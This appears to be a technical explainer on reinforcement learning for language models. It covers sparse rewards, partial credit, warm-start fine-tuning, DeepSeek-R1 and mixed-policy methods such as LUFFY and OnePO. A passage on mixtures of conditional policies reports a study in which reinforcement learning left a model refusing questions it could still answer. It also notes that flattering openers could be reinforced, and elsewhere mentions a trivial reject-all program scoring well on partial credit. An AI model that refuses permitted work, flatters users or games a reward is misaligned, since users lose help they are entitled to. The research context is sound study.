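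A trainer with a large pool of tasks can use success rates to choose among them. LILO (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) favours questions where success varies most, meaning those the model solves about half the time. This rule finds good practice material, but it would never pick the hard task itself until practice on other tasks had begun to transfer to it.

### How large the gap can be

Multiplication provides a finer scale of difficulty than graphs. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model with GRPO to multiply two numbers of equal length. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When they mixed lengths from three to nine digits, the model learned the shorter ones first, then the longer ones, and had some success with nine digits. When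 they used only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero.

Their theory explains why the intermediate lengths matter. A model that gets each of $L$ steps right with probability $s$ solves the task with probability of about $s^L$, and the update from that task is roughly proportional to

$$s^L(1-s).$$

The update is tiny while the task is too hard, because of the factor $s^L$, and again once the model has mastered the task, because of $1-s$. At $s = 0.9$, the model solves 59% of 5-step tasks, 21% of 15-step tasks and 0.9% of 45-step tasks. The 15-step tasks therefore start to contribute while the model is still improving on the 5-step ones, and training on them prepares it for the 45-step tasks.

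If the gap is too large, the updates from the short tasks have almost stopped before the long tasks begin to contribute. In the transformer that Huang and colleagues analyse, $s$ is also lower on longer tasks, because the model has to pick the relevant item out of more candidates. The theory predicts a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. In a small simulation with tasks of 5 and 35 steps, the plateau lasted the whole run.

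Ran-Milo, Alexander and Mendel (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that a simplified transformer learns to traverse a graph from final answers alone if simple examples make up a large enough share of its training data. They also prove that learning becomes infeasible as that share approaches zero.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

Programming tasks allow partial credit because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit on Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text notation for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In the family of puzzles they studied most, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such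 as blue followed by three reds.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles within 128 tries. Training it with GRPO made no progress when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues then started training with the share of tests passed as the reward, and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward.

| Phase | Reward | Length | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
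| Before training | None | None | 0% within 128 tries |
| Warm-up | Share of tests passed | About 100 steps | Below 1% |
| Plateau | All or nothing | About 450 steps | Below 1% |
| After the jump | All or nothing | Until convergence | Nearly 100% |

The warm-up alone would not have been enough. When Sun and colleagues kept using the partial reward, the reward levelled off after about 100 steps and almost no program passed every test. One likely reason is that a factory that rejects every robot can still earn a good score, because it passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

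Still, partial credit can reward progress that the all-or-nothing reward does not. In one failed attempt that Sun and colleagues show, the untrained model planned to track how much of the pattern it had matched, which is the right idea. But its code left out the keywords that declare each node's type and rejected the robot at the first mismatch instead of continuing the search. Code with the keywords but the same faulty search would pass some tests, so partial credit could strengthen correct notation before any program searched correctly.

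A small $p$ would produce a long plateau like this one. Sun and colleagues report a full-pass rate during the warm-up of below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. Each step drew 768 rollouts, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about one success every 13 steps, and even 0.1% would mean an average of less than one per step. As in the one-logit model, the average reward looks flat while $p$ is this small, although each success makes the next one more likely.

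Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden learning after a long delay, and say it marks the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Their curves may show that, but they would look much the same on a linear scale if the model had already been succeeding on rare occasions and its success rate had multiplied steadily. A trainer can distinguish the two cases by counting full successes and plotting their rate on a logarithmic scale. This is worth checking before stopping a run, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors.

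Nemotron-14B, a model from another family, showed the same plateau and jump. Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau by saving successful programs and adding up to three of them to later batches for the same puzzle. The jump came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly. This kind of replay can begin only after the model has succeeded at least once.

### A behaviour with two steps

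The laptop assistant example shows why partial credit and easier tasks both help. Suppose the model writes notes before it replies, and asks about the budget only if it has noted that the budget is missing. It makes that note with probability $a$. Once it has made the note, it asks with probability $b$ and otherwise assumes a figure. The probability that it asks is therefore $p = ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.01, $p$ is one in ten thousand.

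If the grader rewards only asking, the logit of the first step moves at a speed of $ab(1-a)$, or about 0.0001. If the grader gives a reward of 1 for the note, the speed is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.01, which is 100 times as fast. Rewarded samples are also about 100 times as common, because a training step of 2,048 rollouts contains about 20 replies with the note, while a complete success appears only once in about five training steps.

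Under the all-or-nothing reward, the two probabilities stay equal and rise together. The time until the model asks in half its replies, which requires $a = b \approx 0.707$, is

$$\int_{0.01}^{0.707} \frac{da}{a^3(1-a)^2} \approx 5{,}200.$$

Now suppose the trainer rewards the note alone until $a$ reaches 0.9. This takes about 120 units of time and raises $p$ to 0.009, or about 18 complete successes per step. The trainer then switches to the full reward, and after about 120 more units the model asks in half its replies. The total is about 240 units, roughly a twentieth of the time needed without partial credit.

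An easier task can have the same effect. Suppose some users write "I haven't decided on a budget yet", and the model asks half the time after noting this. On those prompts, $b$ is 0.5, so the full reward moves the first logit 50 times as fast as on the original request. If the habit of noting what is missing carries over to other prompts, $p$ also rises for "recommend a laptop". In the graph puzzle, searching branch by branch carried over in this way.

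The trainer should eventually remove the partial reward. A reply that notes the missing budget and then guesses earns this reward without showing the behaviour, so mediocre replies like it can become common and replace better ones.

### Conditions under which these remedies fail

Easier tasks fail when they don't exercise the missing step, even if their difficulty is right. Sun and colleagues tried a sequence of easier puzzles in place of the partial reward. After some basic puzzle families, one version of the training used pattern-matching puzzles, and the other used puzzles about comparing binary numbers. The two families were about equally hard. The pattern-matching version reached near-complete success on the target puzzles, while the success rate of the binary-number version stayed low.

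Sometimes no suitable series exists. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own practice problems. They took competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and made two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, writes problems with answers, and the other, the student, trains on them for ten steps. The teacher never sees the hard problems, but it is rewarded for the student's improvement on them.

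On the hard problems from one benchmark, the practice raised single-try success about fourfold and success within 32 tries about twofold, even though most of the teacher's answers were wrong. But the method takes a lot of compute, because every teacher update requires many short student runs. It also needs some students to solve a hard problem, since otherwise every teacher reward is zero. That was possible here because $p$ can be above zero even after 128 failures.

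Partial credit fails when the model can earn it without getting closer to the full behaviour. In a harder Manufactoria family, the factory has to put two colours at the front of the tape, but its machines can add colour only at the end. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all. Giving the laptop assistant partial credit for any question would reward a list of guesses that ends with a question. The trainer should check whether replies that earn partial credit lead to full success more often than other replies do.

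Some behaviours have no parts to reward separately. If the assistant replies without writing notes first, its first word may decide whether it asks or guesses, and the grader then sees either a question or a list. Similarly, a short answer either admits ignorance or states a guess. Easier prompts may still help if the model sometimes makes the right choice on them. If it never does, the trainer has to demonstrate the right choice.

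## Supervised training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A warm start is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations before ordinary reinforcement learning. It only has to make the behaviour common enough to sample. The model does not need to imitate the demonstrations well, because reinforcement learning can separate good questions from bad ones once both appear in the rollouts.

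Suppose the laptop assistant asks about the budget once in 10,000 replies. Only about 0.16% of groups of 16 rollouts then contain the question at least once. If fine-tuning raises the behaviour probability $p$ to 0.05, about 56% of groups do.

| $p$ | Average successes in a group of 16 | Groups with both successes and failures | Successes per step of 2,048 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.16% | 0.2 |
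| 0.01 | 0.16 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 56% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 8 | almost 100% | 1,024 |
| 0.99 | 15.8 | 15% | 2,028 |

In the one-logit model, supervised training takes 6.3 units of time to raise $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.05, and reinforcement then takes another 25 to raise it to 0.5. Reinforcement alone would take 10,017 units to raise $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.5.

### Collecting and filtering the demonstrations

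The easiest way to get demonstrations is to generate them with the model itself, if it asks questions when an added instruction tells it to. Once one of its own questions has begun, most of the remaining tokens are already probable, so they produce small gradients, and training mainly changes whether the model asks. A stronger model or a person can write the demonstrations instead, but the model being trained then also learns the writer's vocabulary and habits.

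Demonstrations can also come from an earlier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, then used that model's solutions to prepare a successor, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of the company's paper, describes the procedure. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero at temperature 1, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. It used simple rules to remove solutions that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it using their rewrites as examples, and people checked the results.

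The trainer should first filter the laptop assistant's demonstrations with the grader that reinforcement learning will use. If a demonstration fails that grader, fine-tuning makes the reply more likely and reinforcement learning then makes it less likely. The filter can be looser when the demonstrations only need to teach a habit, since priming Llama with backtracking worked even when every final answer was wrong. The trainer should also remove near-duplicates. If 900 of 1,000 demonstrations use the words "What is your budget?", the model will learn that sentence and may stop asking what the laptop is for.

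The set also needs requests that already include the budget, paired with direct answers. Otherwise the fine-tuned model may ask everyone for a budget, including users who have just given one, without learning when the question is needed.

### When to hand over

The trainer can save a copy of the model every few dozen steps and count how often the behaviour appears on prompts not used in the demonstrations, using the sampling settings planned for the reinforcement learning run. At $p = 0.05$, sixteen replies to each of 200 prompts would contain about 160 questions. The trainer should again count each prompt separately, since the average does not show which prompts give GRPO no contrast.

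A 5% success rate is a reasonable target for groups of 16, though not a fixed threshold. A group of 64 has the same chance of containing a success at a rate of about 1.3%.

Stopping there limits how much the model also learns the demonstrations' tone, length and particular choice of question. Each further pass makes these more likely at the expense of the alternatives. If fine-tuning makes a better question rare because the demonstrations happened not to include it, reinforcement learning then has to recover it. The one-logit model omits this effect because it has only one thing to learn. In that model, another four units of supervised training would take $p$ from 0.05 to one half, compared with 25 units of reinforcement.

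In the extreme case, the model copies the demonstrations so closely that all the replies in each group earn the same reward. If that reward is 0.6 out of 1, the model could still improve a lot, but it has no differences in reward within a group to learn from.

### Why the rewards have to vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. If $V(x;\theta)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1, then

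$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\big(\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\big)^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to a change in the weights. STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's replies. When nearly all replies get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low.

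For a grader that gives 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so for small $p$ the bound shrinks only as $p^{1/3}$. Between $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.0001$ it falls by a factor of about 8, while the factor $p$ in the exact gradient falls by a factor of 500. The theorem is loose for yes-or-no behaviour, but it also covers graded rewards. Earlier results on softmax policies, including those of Schaul and Mei, concerned models that almost always give the same output. Language models seldom do that, but they can write thousands of different laptop lists that all earn 0.6.

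The same limit applies to PPO, because its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round. Adam does not remove the limit either, because the other prompts in the batch still dominate each step.

Supervised training doesn't have this limit, because its gradient need not vanish until the model fits the demonstrations. For a linear model with unrelated inputs and a small learning rate, Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement takes time at least on the order of $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ to make the correct answer the most probable one, while supervised training takes at most on the order of $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$. With a yes-or-no reward, these bounds become $1/p$ and $\log(1/p)$, as in the one-logit model.

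#### Evidence from a text benchmark

Razin and colleagues tested the small models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, rewards were low and hardly varied on many prompts. One of the three was NarrativeQA, where the model must answer questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its replies differed in wording but earned about the same low reward.

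Reinforcement learning with PPO changed rewards less on prompts whose rewards initially varied little than on other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much that reward later changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised training on datasets with more of these low-variation prompts.

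These results could reflect too few samples, since a rare good answer may never appear. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn the examples whose rewarded label was outside the set in a reasonable time, but it learned the others easily. Supervised training learned both kinds quickly.

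They then compared possible remedies on NarrativeQA. For each of the first three, the table gives the best of three settings.

| Training | Average reward on the training set |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
| Bonus for varied output | 0.080 |
| Supervised training first, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

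A supervised phase with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual optimization steps still led to 96% of the final reward that a full supervised phase gave. Reinforcement learning itself added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after a supervised phase as it did without one.

Later experiments support the main point. GRPO made no progress on the large star graphs that its model never solved, and MaxRL's maze solver needed training on correct paths before it could learn from reward. But the benchmark numbers may not apply to current models. GPT-2 and T5-base had little training in following instructions, so prompts on which every reply fails in the same way were probably more common than they would be today. A warm start can also be insufficient, as it has been for teaching a model a made-up fact and for hard mathematics problems.

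### R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The starting score of 15.6% explains much of this success, because at that rate a group of 16 rollouts, the size DeepSeek used, contains 2.5 correct solutions on average. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters, and its pretraining text included a large amount of worked reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero had no separate fine-tuning on demonstrations, its base model had already been trained on many.

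DeepSeek also found that pure reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their replies grew longer and became repetitive. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large base model. However, it also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps without demonstrations. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The behaviour a base model can already produce therefore seems to matter, as well as its size.

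R1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero, but DeepSeek fine-tuned it on demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 further examples and then ran a second round.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after warm start | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
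| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand demonstrations raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before any reinforcement learning. From these demonstrations, the model learned reasoning that R1-Zero had developed through reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues compare the 59.0% with R1-Zero's 77.9% and describe the drop as a partial loss of reasoning, caused by the small number of demonstrations. The base model's score is a fairer starting point, because the fine-tuned model was not trained from R1-Zero.

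The closest comparison of training with and without a warm start is between R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning and R1-Zero, which had no warm start. At that stage, R1 was worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science but better at programming and following instructions. However, R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which lowered its performance slightly. Its replies were limited to 32,768 tokens throughout, while R1-Zero's limit doubled after 8,200 steps, when its score jumped. Because of these other differences, the results don't establish whether the warm start helped or hurt R1's mathematics.

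It is more informative about instruction following, where almost the whole gain over R1-Zero was present before the first reinforcement learning stage. The reward for correct answers did little to train this skill in R1-Zero, which scored 46.6%, below the base model's 58.6%.

DeepSeek also compared demonstrations with reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning it on R1's 800,000 examples instead, without reinforcement learning, brought it to 72.6%. Copying a stronger model clearly worked better here, but the comparison tested demonstrations as a replacement for reinforcement learning, not as preparation for it.

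#### What the warm start cost

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities a model already has. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the base model scored 90.1% and the warm-started model 85.7%. The score rose to 91.9% after reinforcement learning, fell to 86.4% after the second fine-tuning, and recovered to 91.8% in the final model. Since reinforcement learning fully restored the scores, the fine-tuned models had probably kept most of the knowledge but become less reliable at using it. The score fell after the second fine-tuning even though about 200,000 of its 800,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Including such data is still a sensible precaution, but a trainer should also test old abilities after every stage.

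DeepSeek used the warm start mainly to help users, who find reasoning easier to follow when it reads like a person thinking aloud. R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than that of R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the style to its own design choices rather than to human-like intelligence in the model. A model can learn to write "let me check that" from demonstrations without getting any better at checking. A trainer can test whether the checks are real by planting errors in half-finished solutions and counting how often the model corrects them.

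DeepSeek also argues that human-written demonstrations can hold a model back, because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on a result and verify it. This is plausible, but the comparison with R1 does not test it, since R1's demonstrations came from R1-Zero and the annotators wanted them to include reflection and verification.

### Several policies in one model

Demonstrations can also teach a model several policies at once, and reinforcement learning may then select one for reasons the trainer did not intend. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models in which this selection is easy to observe.

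In one experiment, the demonstrations were replies to multiple-choice questions by two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each prompt carries the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions are otherwise identical. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Every reply begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning on 1,500 such replies, Gemma 3 1B answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

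Barzdukas and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B, where it now refused the same questions even though it could still do them. When training used label B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob, and accuracy under label A collapsed.

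"I am Alice" became nearly universal because it came before the answers that scored well, even though the reward was not based on names. Similarly, if the best questions in a demonstration set all open with "Great choice!", reinforcement learning may strengthen the compliment along with the question.

#### Why a common policy beats an equally good one

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the selection by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Each policy has its own logit, share of the replies and average reward on the training prompts. The softmax equation for single replies then applies to whole policies. Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. If two policies earn the maximum, the more common one pulls further ahead, because their logits grow at rates proportional to their shares.

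In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled prompts with years and mixed demonstrations of three policies. Each policy answers questions up to a cutoff year and refuses later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the demonstrations, respectively. Reinforcement learning on prompts from 2025 then gives the same reward to the policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026, since both answer those prompts.

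The 2025 policy came to account for 81% of replies. In the idealised equation, its lead over the 2026 policy grows from 3 to 1 to about 11 to 1 by that point, even though the 2026 policy would have been more useful later. After a second round of training, on prompts from 2026, 96% of replies followed the 2026 policy. Accuracy on prompts from 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because no demonstration had shown a policy that answers them.

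The selection also worked with 20 policies, each answering under three of six labels. Each policy began with a share of about 5%, if the shares were even. After reinforcement learning on three of the labels, the one policy that answered under all three had a share of nearly 100%, and accuracy under the other three labels had fallen to zero.

These models are deliberately artificial, with explicit labels and demonstrations that include refusals no ordinary trainer would want. The two-policy result also held for other models, up to Gemma 3 27B, and for two real question sets used in place of the labels. The separation was less complete when the policies differed by reasoning language instead of by name. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make all these changes at once, so it remains unknown how often ordinary fine-tuning creates such a mixture.

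### Choosing demonstrations that generalise

Suppose every demonstration of asking a clarifying question concerns electronics. The fine-tuned model might contain one policy that asks whenever an important fact is missing and another that asks only when someone is shopping for a device. Both earn full reward on laptop requests. If the narrow policy is more common after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on laptop requests will increase the difference in frequency, and the assistant may still guess missing details when a user wants a flight.

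The trainer can make the broad policy more common by demonstrating clarifying questions about travel, recipes and code as well as laptops. The demonstrations should also include direct answers to complete requests, in the same areas and the same style, so that a missing fact is the only reliable sign that the model should ask. If a stronger model wrote the questions and people wrote the direct answers, the style of the prompts or replies could become a second sign.

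The prompts used in reinforcement learning need some of this variety too. On laptop prompts alone, the broad and narrow policies earn the same reward, so training does not favour the broad one. Including a few flight requests in each batch would give the broad policy a higher average reward. The trainer should also keep one kind of request, such as recipes, out of reinforcement learning and measure $p$ on it before and after the run. If asking becomes more common for laptops and flights but rarer for recipes, the run has probably selected a narrow policy, and the demonstrations or the training prompts need to include more kinds of request.

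## Mixing whole demonstrations into reinforcement learning

After a warm start, the trainer stops using the demonstrations and the model learns only from its own replies. In mixed-policy training, the trainer instead adds a demonstration to the rollout group and compares its reward with those of the model's replies. The group then contains a success even if all the model's replies fail. As those replies improve, the demonstration has less influence on training.

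*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of one demonstration and seven rollouts. For the laptop request, the demonstration could be "What is your budget, and what will you use it for?" The grader scores all eight replies. The paper leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. If all seven rollouts guess, the mean reward is 0.125, so the demonstration gets an advantage of +0.875 and each guess gets −0.125. If three rollouts ask, the demonstration's advantage falls to 0.5, and if all seven ask, it is 0. The trainer then updates the model on all eight replies.

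In the group with seven guesses, each guess has the same advantage, so their effects cancel out on average. Any consistent push towards asking therefore has to come from the demonstration.

Researchers in games and robotics combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning well before anyone did so with language models. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (2017) kept recorded human play in the memory that an Atari-playing program learned from. Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient, developed around the same time to train a simulated robot hand, added an imitation term that shrank during training. The usual way of adding demonstrations to GRPO multiplies the update for a demonstrated action by that action's current probability, which neither of these earlier methods does.

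### How the small factor returns

Demonstration tokens also need a probability ratio. The standard denominator is the probability that the demonstration's source assigned to the token, but trainers often don't have this number. A human writer has no token probabilities, the provider of a closed model may not release them, and another model may split the text into tokens differently. Yan and colleagues therefore set the denominator to 1.

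In the rest of this section, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to one demonstration token, given the text before it. With a denominator of 1, the token contributes $A\,p$ to the objective, where $A$ is the demonstration's advantage. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta (A\,p) = A\,p\,\nabla_\theta \log p,$$

and the update to the token's logit $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial (A\,p)}{\partial z} = A\,p\,(1-p).$$

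Supervised training on the same token gives $1-p$. Demonstrations were meant to remove the factor $p$, but the probability ratio reintroduces it. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the result gradient starvation.

Knowing the author's probabilities would not solve the problem. Let $\mu$ be the author's distribution over whole replies. If the author could have written anything the model might write, then

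$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient. The ratio counts each reply as often as the model itself would have produced it, which for a missing behaviour is almost never. In ordinary GRPO, an improbable token hardly ever appears in a rollout, though it gets nearly a full update when it does. Mixed-policy training with a constant denominator makes the token appear every time, but gives it almost no update.

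The demonstration's other tokens still get sizeable updates. Suppose the model gives "What" a probability of 0.0002 as the first word of its reply, and gives "budget" a probability of 0.5 once the question has begun. The update for "budget" is then more than 1,000 times as large as the update for "What", so training would improve the wording of a question that the model almost never starts.

### LUFFY's shaping function

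LUFFY, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, replaces the ratio $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

This function rises steeply when $p$ is small and flattens as $p$ grows, so it moves some of the update from probable tokens to improbable ones. The update to the logit becomes

$$A\,\frac{\gamma\,p\,(1-p)}{(p+\gamma)^2}.$$

For an advantage of 1, the three kinds of update compare as follows.

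| Token probability | Denominator of 1 | LUFFY | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

Shaping multiplies the update by at most $1/\gamma$, or ten. For very small $p$, the update is about $10p$, so it still shrinks in proportion to $p$. Tokens with a probability of about 0.08 get the largest update, and those above about 0.22 get a smaller update than they would without shaping.

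The one-logit model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one token decides whether the model asks, every batch contains a demonstration, and the demonstration's advantage stays at 1. Raising the token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.05 takes about 9,990 units of time with a denominator of 1, about 1,010 with LUFFY's shaping, and 6.3 with supervised training.

#### Results in mathematics

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps on problems from a set of 45,000, each with a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

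| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised training only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY beat the warm start by about two points in mathematics and by 13 in other subjects, and used 59% as much GPU time. Part of the saving came from shorter replies, because the fine-tuned model copied R1's long style and each of its rollouts took more GPU time. But the supervised phase ran for three epochs on R1's solutions, far longer than a warm start needs just to make a behaviour common enough to sample. A shorter phase might have lost less in the other subjects.

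Adding demonstrations with a denominator of 1 and no shaping gave a mathematics score of 44.4, slightly below reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The model improved quickly at first and then levelled off, and its output became predictable sooner than in ordinary training. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model learning mainly from demonstration tokens to which it already assigned high probability. Shaping raised the score to 47.8, and then removing clipping from the model's own rollouts raised it to 50.1, so shaping accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. Neither change helped in training without demonstrations.

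On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY, which adds demonstrations. On an easier set, both methods worked. This is good evidence that demonstrations can make learning possible in a run that would otherwise have no successes, even when the shaped update is still proportional to $p$. Many tokens in a mathematical solution are probably only moderately surprising to the model, and LUFFY helps most with such tokens. The method is less suited to a laptop assistant that almost never starts a question, because the token it needs to learn is very improbable.

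LUFFY's model also copied R1 less than the supervised fine-tuned model did. On 1,000 held-out problems, its solutions scored 44.8 for word overlap with R1's, compared with 57.5 for the fine-tuned model and 8.8 for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's incorrect solutions were often very long and made no progress toward an answer.

### OnePO's floor, rescaling and retirement

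Chen and colleagues developed a method called OnePO and used it to train HuatuoGPT-3, a series of medical models. OnePO removes the factor $p$ for improbable tokens instead of reducing its effect, and drops each demonstration once the model can match it.

The first change is a probability floor, $c = 0.1$. The ratio for a demonstration token is

$$\rho = \frac{p}{\max(p_{\text{old}},\, c)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability at the start of the round. Below the floor, the denominator is 0.1, so the logit update is $10\,A\,p\,(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$ this is 0.01, almost the same as LUFFY's 0.0098.

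The second change multiplies the objective by $c/\bar p$ when the token starts the round below the floor and the demonstration has a positive advantage. Here $\bar p$ has the same value as $p$, but the software treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The two corrections cancel:

$$\frac{p}{c}\cdot\frac{c}{\bar p} = \frac{p}{\bar p}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(A\,\frac{p}{\bar p}\right) = A\,(1-p).$$

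This is the supervised update multiplied by the advantage. At $p = 0.001$ and an advantage of 1, it is 0.999.

Dividing by the token's own earlier probability, as GRPO does for rollouts, would also give a first update of $A(1-p)$. But clipping would stop the increase once the token's probability had risen by 28%, the limit in these experiments, so a token at 0.001 could reach only about 0.00128 in one round. With the floor, clipping begins at $1.28c$, or 0.128, so the same token can become more than 100 times as likely before the next batch. Once a token starts a round above the floor, neither correction applies and GRPO's ordinary limit takes effect.

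The third change is a rule that Chen and colleagues call Teacher Retirement. For each prompt, the model samples a full group of eight replies. If the demonstration scores higher than the best of them, it replaces one of the eight at random. Otherwise the trainer leaves it out of that update. With a reward of 0 or 1, OnePO therefore uses a demonstration only when all eight replies failed, a case GRPO cannot learn from. The demonstration enters 66% of groups if the model asks in 5% of its replies, and 6% of groups if the model asks in 30%.

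Retiring demonstrations matters more when rewards are graded. Suppose the model's replies earn between 0.3 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5, and the demonstration earns 0.6. The demonstration scores above the mean, so its advantage is positive and training keeps making it more likely, even though the model has already written a better reply.

### Learning about a drug that doesn't exist

Chen and colleagues compared four methods, using the same reinforcement learning settings, to test whether each could teach something the model entirely lacked. They invented a drug called AHA-Medicine. The prompt asked for the most powerful medicine of 2026, and the demonstration named the drug and described its supposed effects. A reply received a reward of 0.5 for repeating this description and 1 for also recognising that the drug was fictitious. The demonstration did not reveal that it was.

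- **Reinforcement learning alone** failed, because no rollout ever mentioned the drug.
- **Standard mixed-policy training** stayed near zero, although the demonstration named the drug.
- **Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning** reached 0.5 and stayed there.
- **OnePO** reached 0.5 within seven steps and later rose to 1.

The token probabilities support the gradient-starvation explanation. The tokens of the drug's name started with an average log-probability of −6.97, or about 0.0009 per token. By the eighth step of OnePO, the average had risen to −0.01, or about 0.99 per token. Without the rescaling term, it was still −6.64, and the model had not learned the description after 100 steps. Since OnePO without rescaling gives improbable tokens about the same update as LUFFY, LUFFY's shaping would probably have been too weak here as well.

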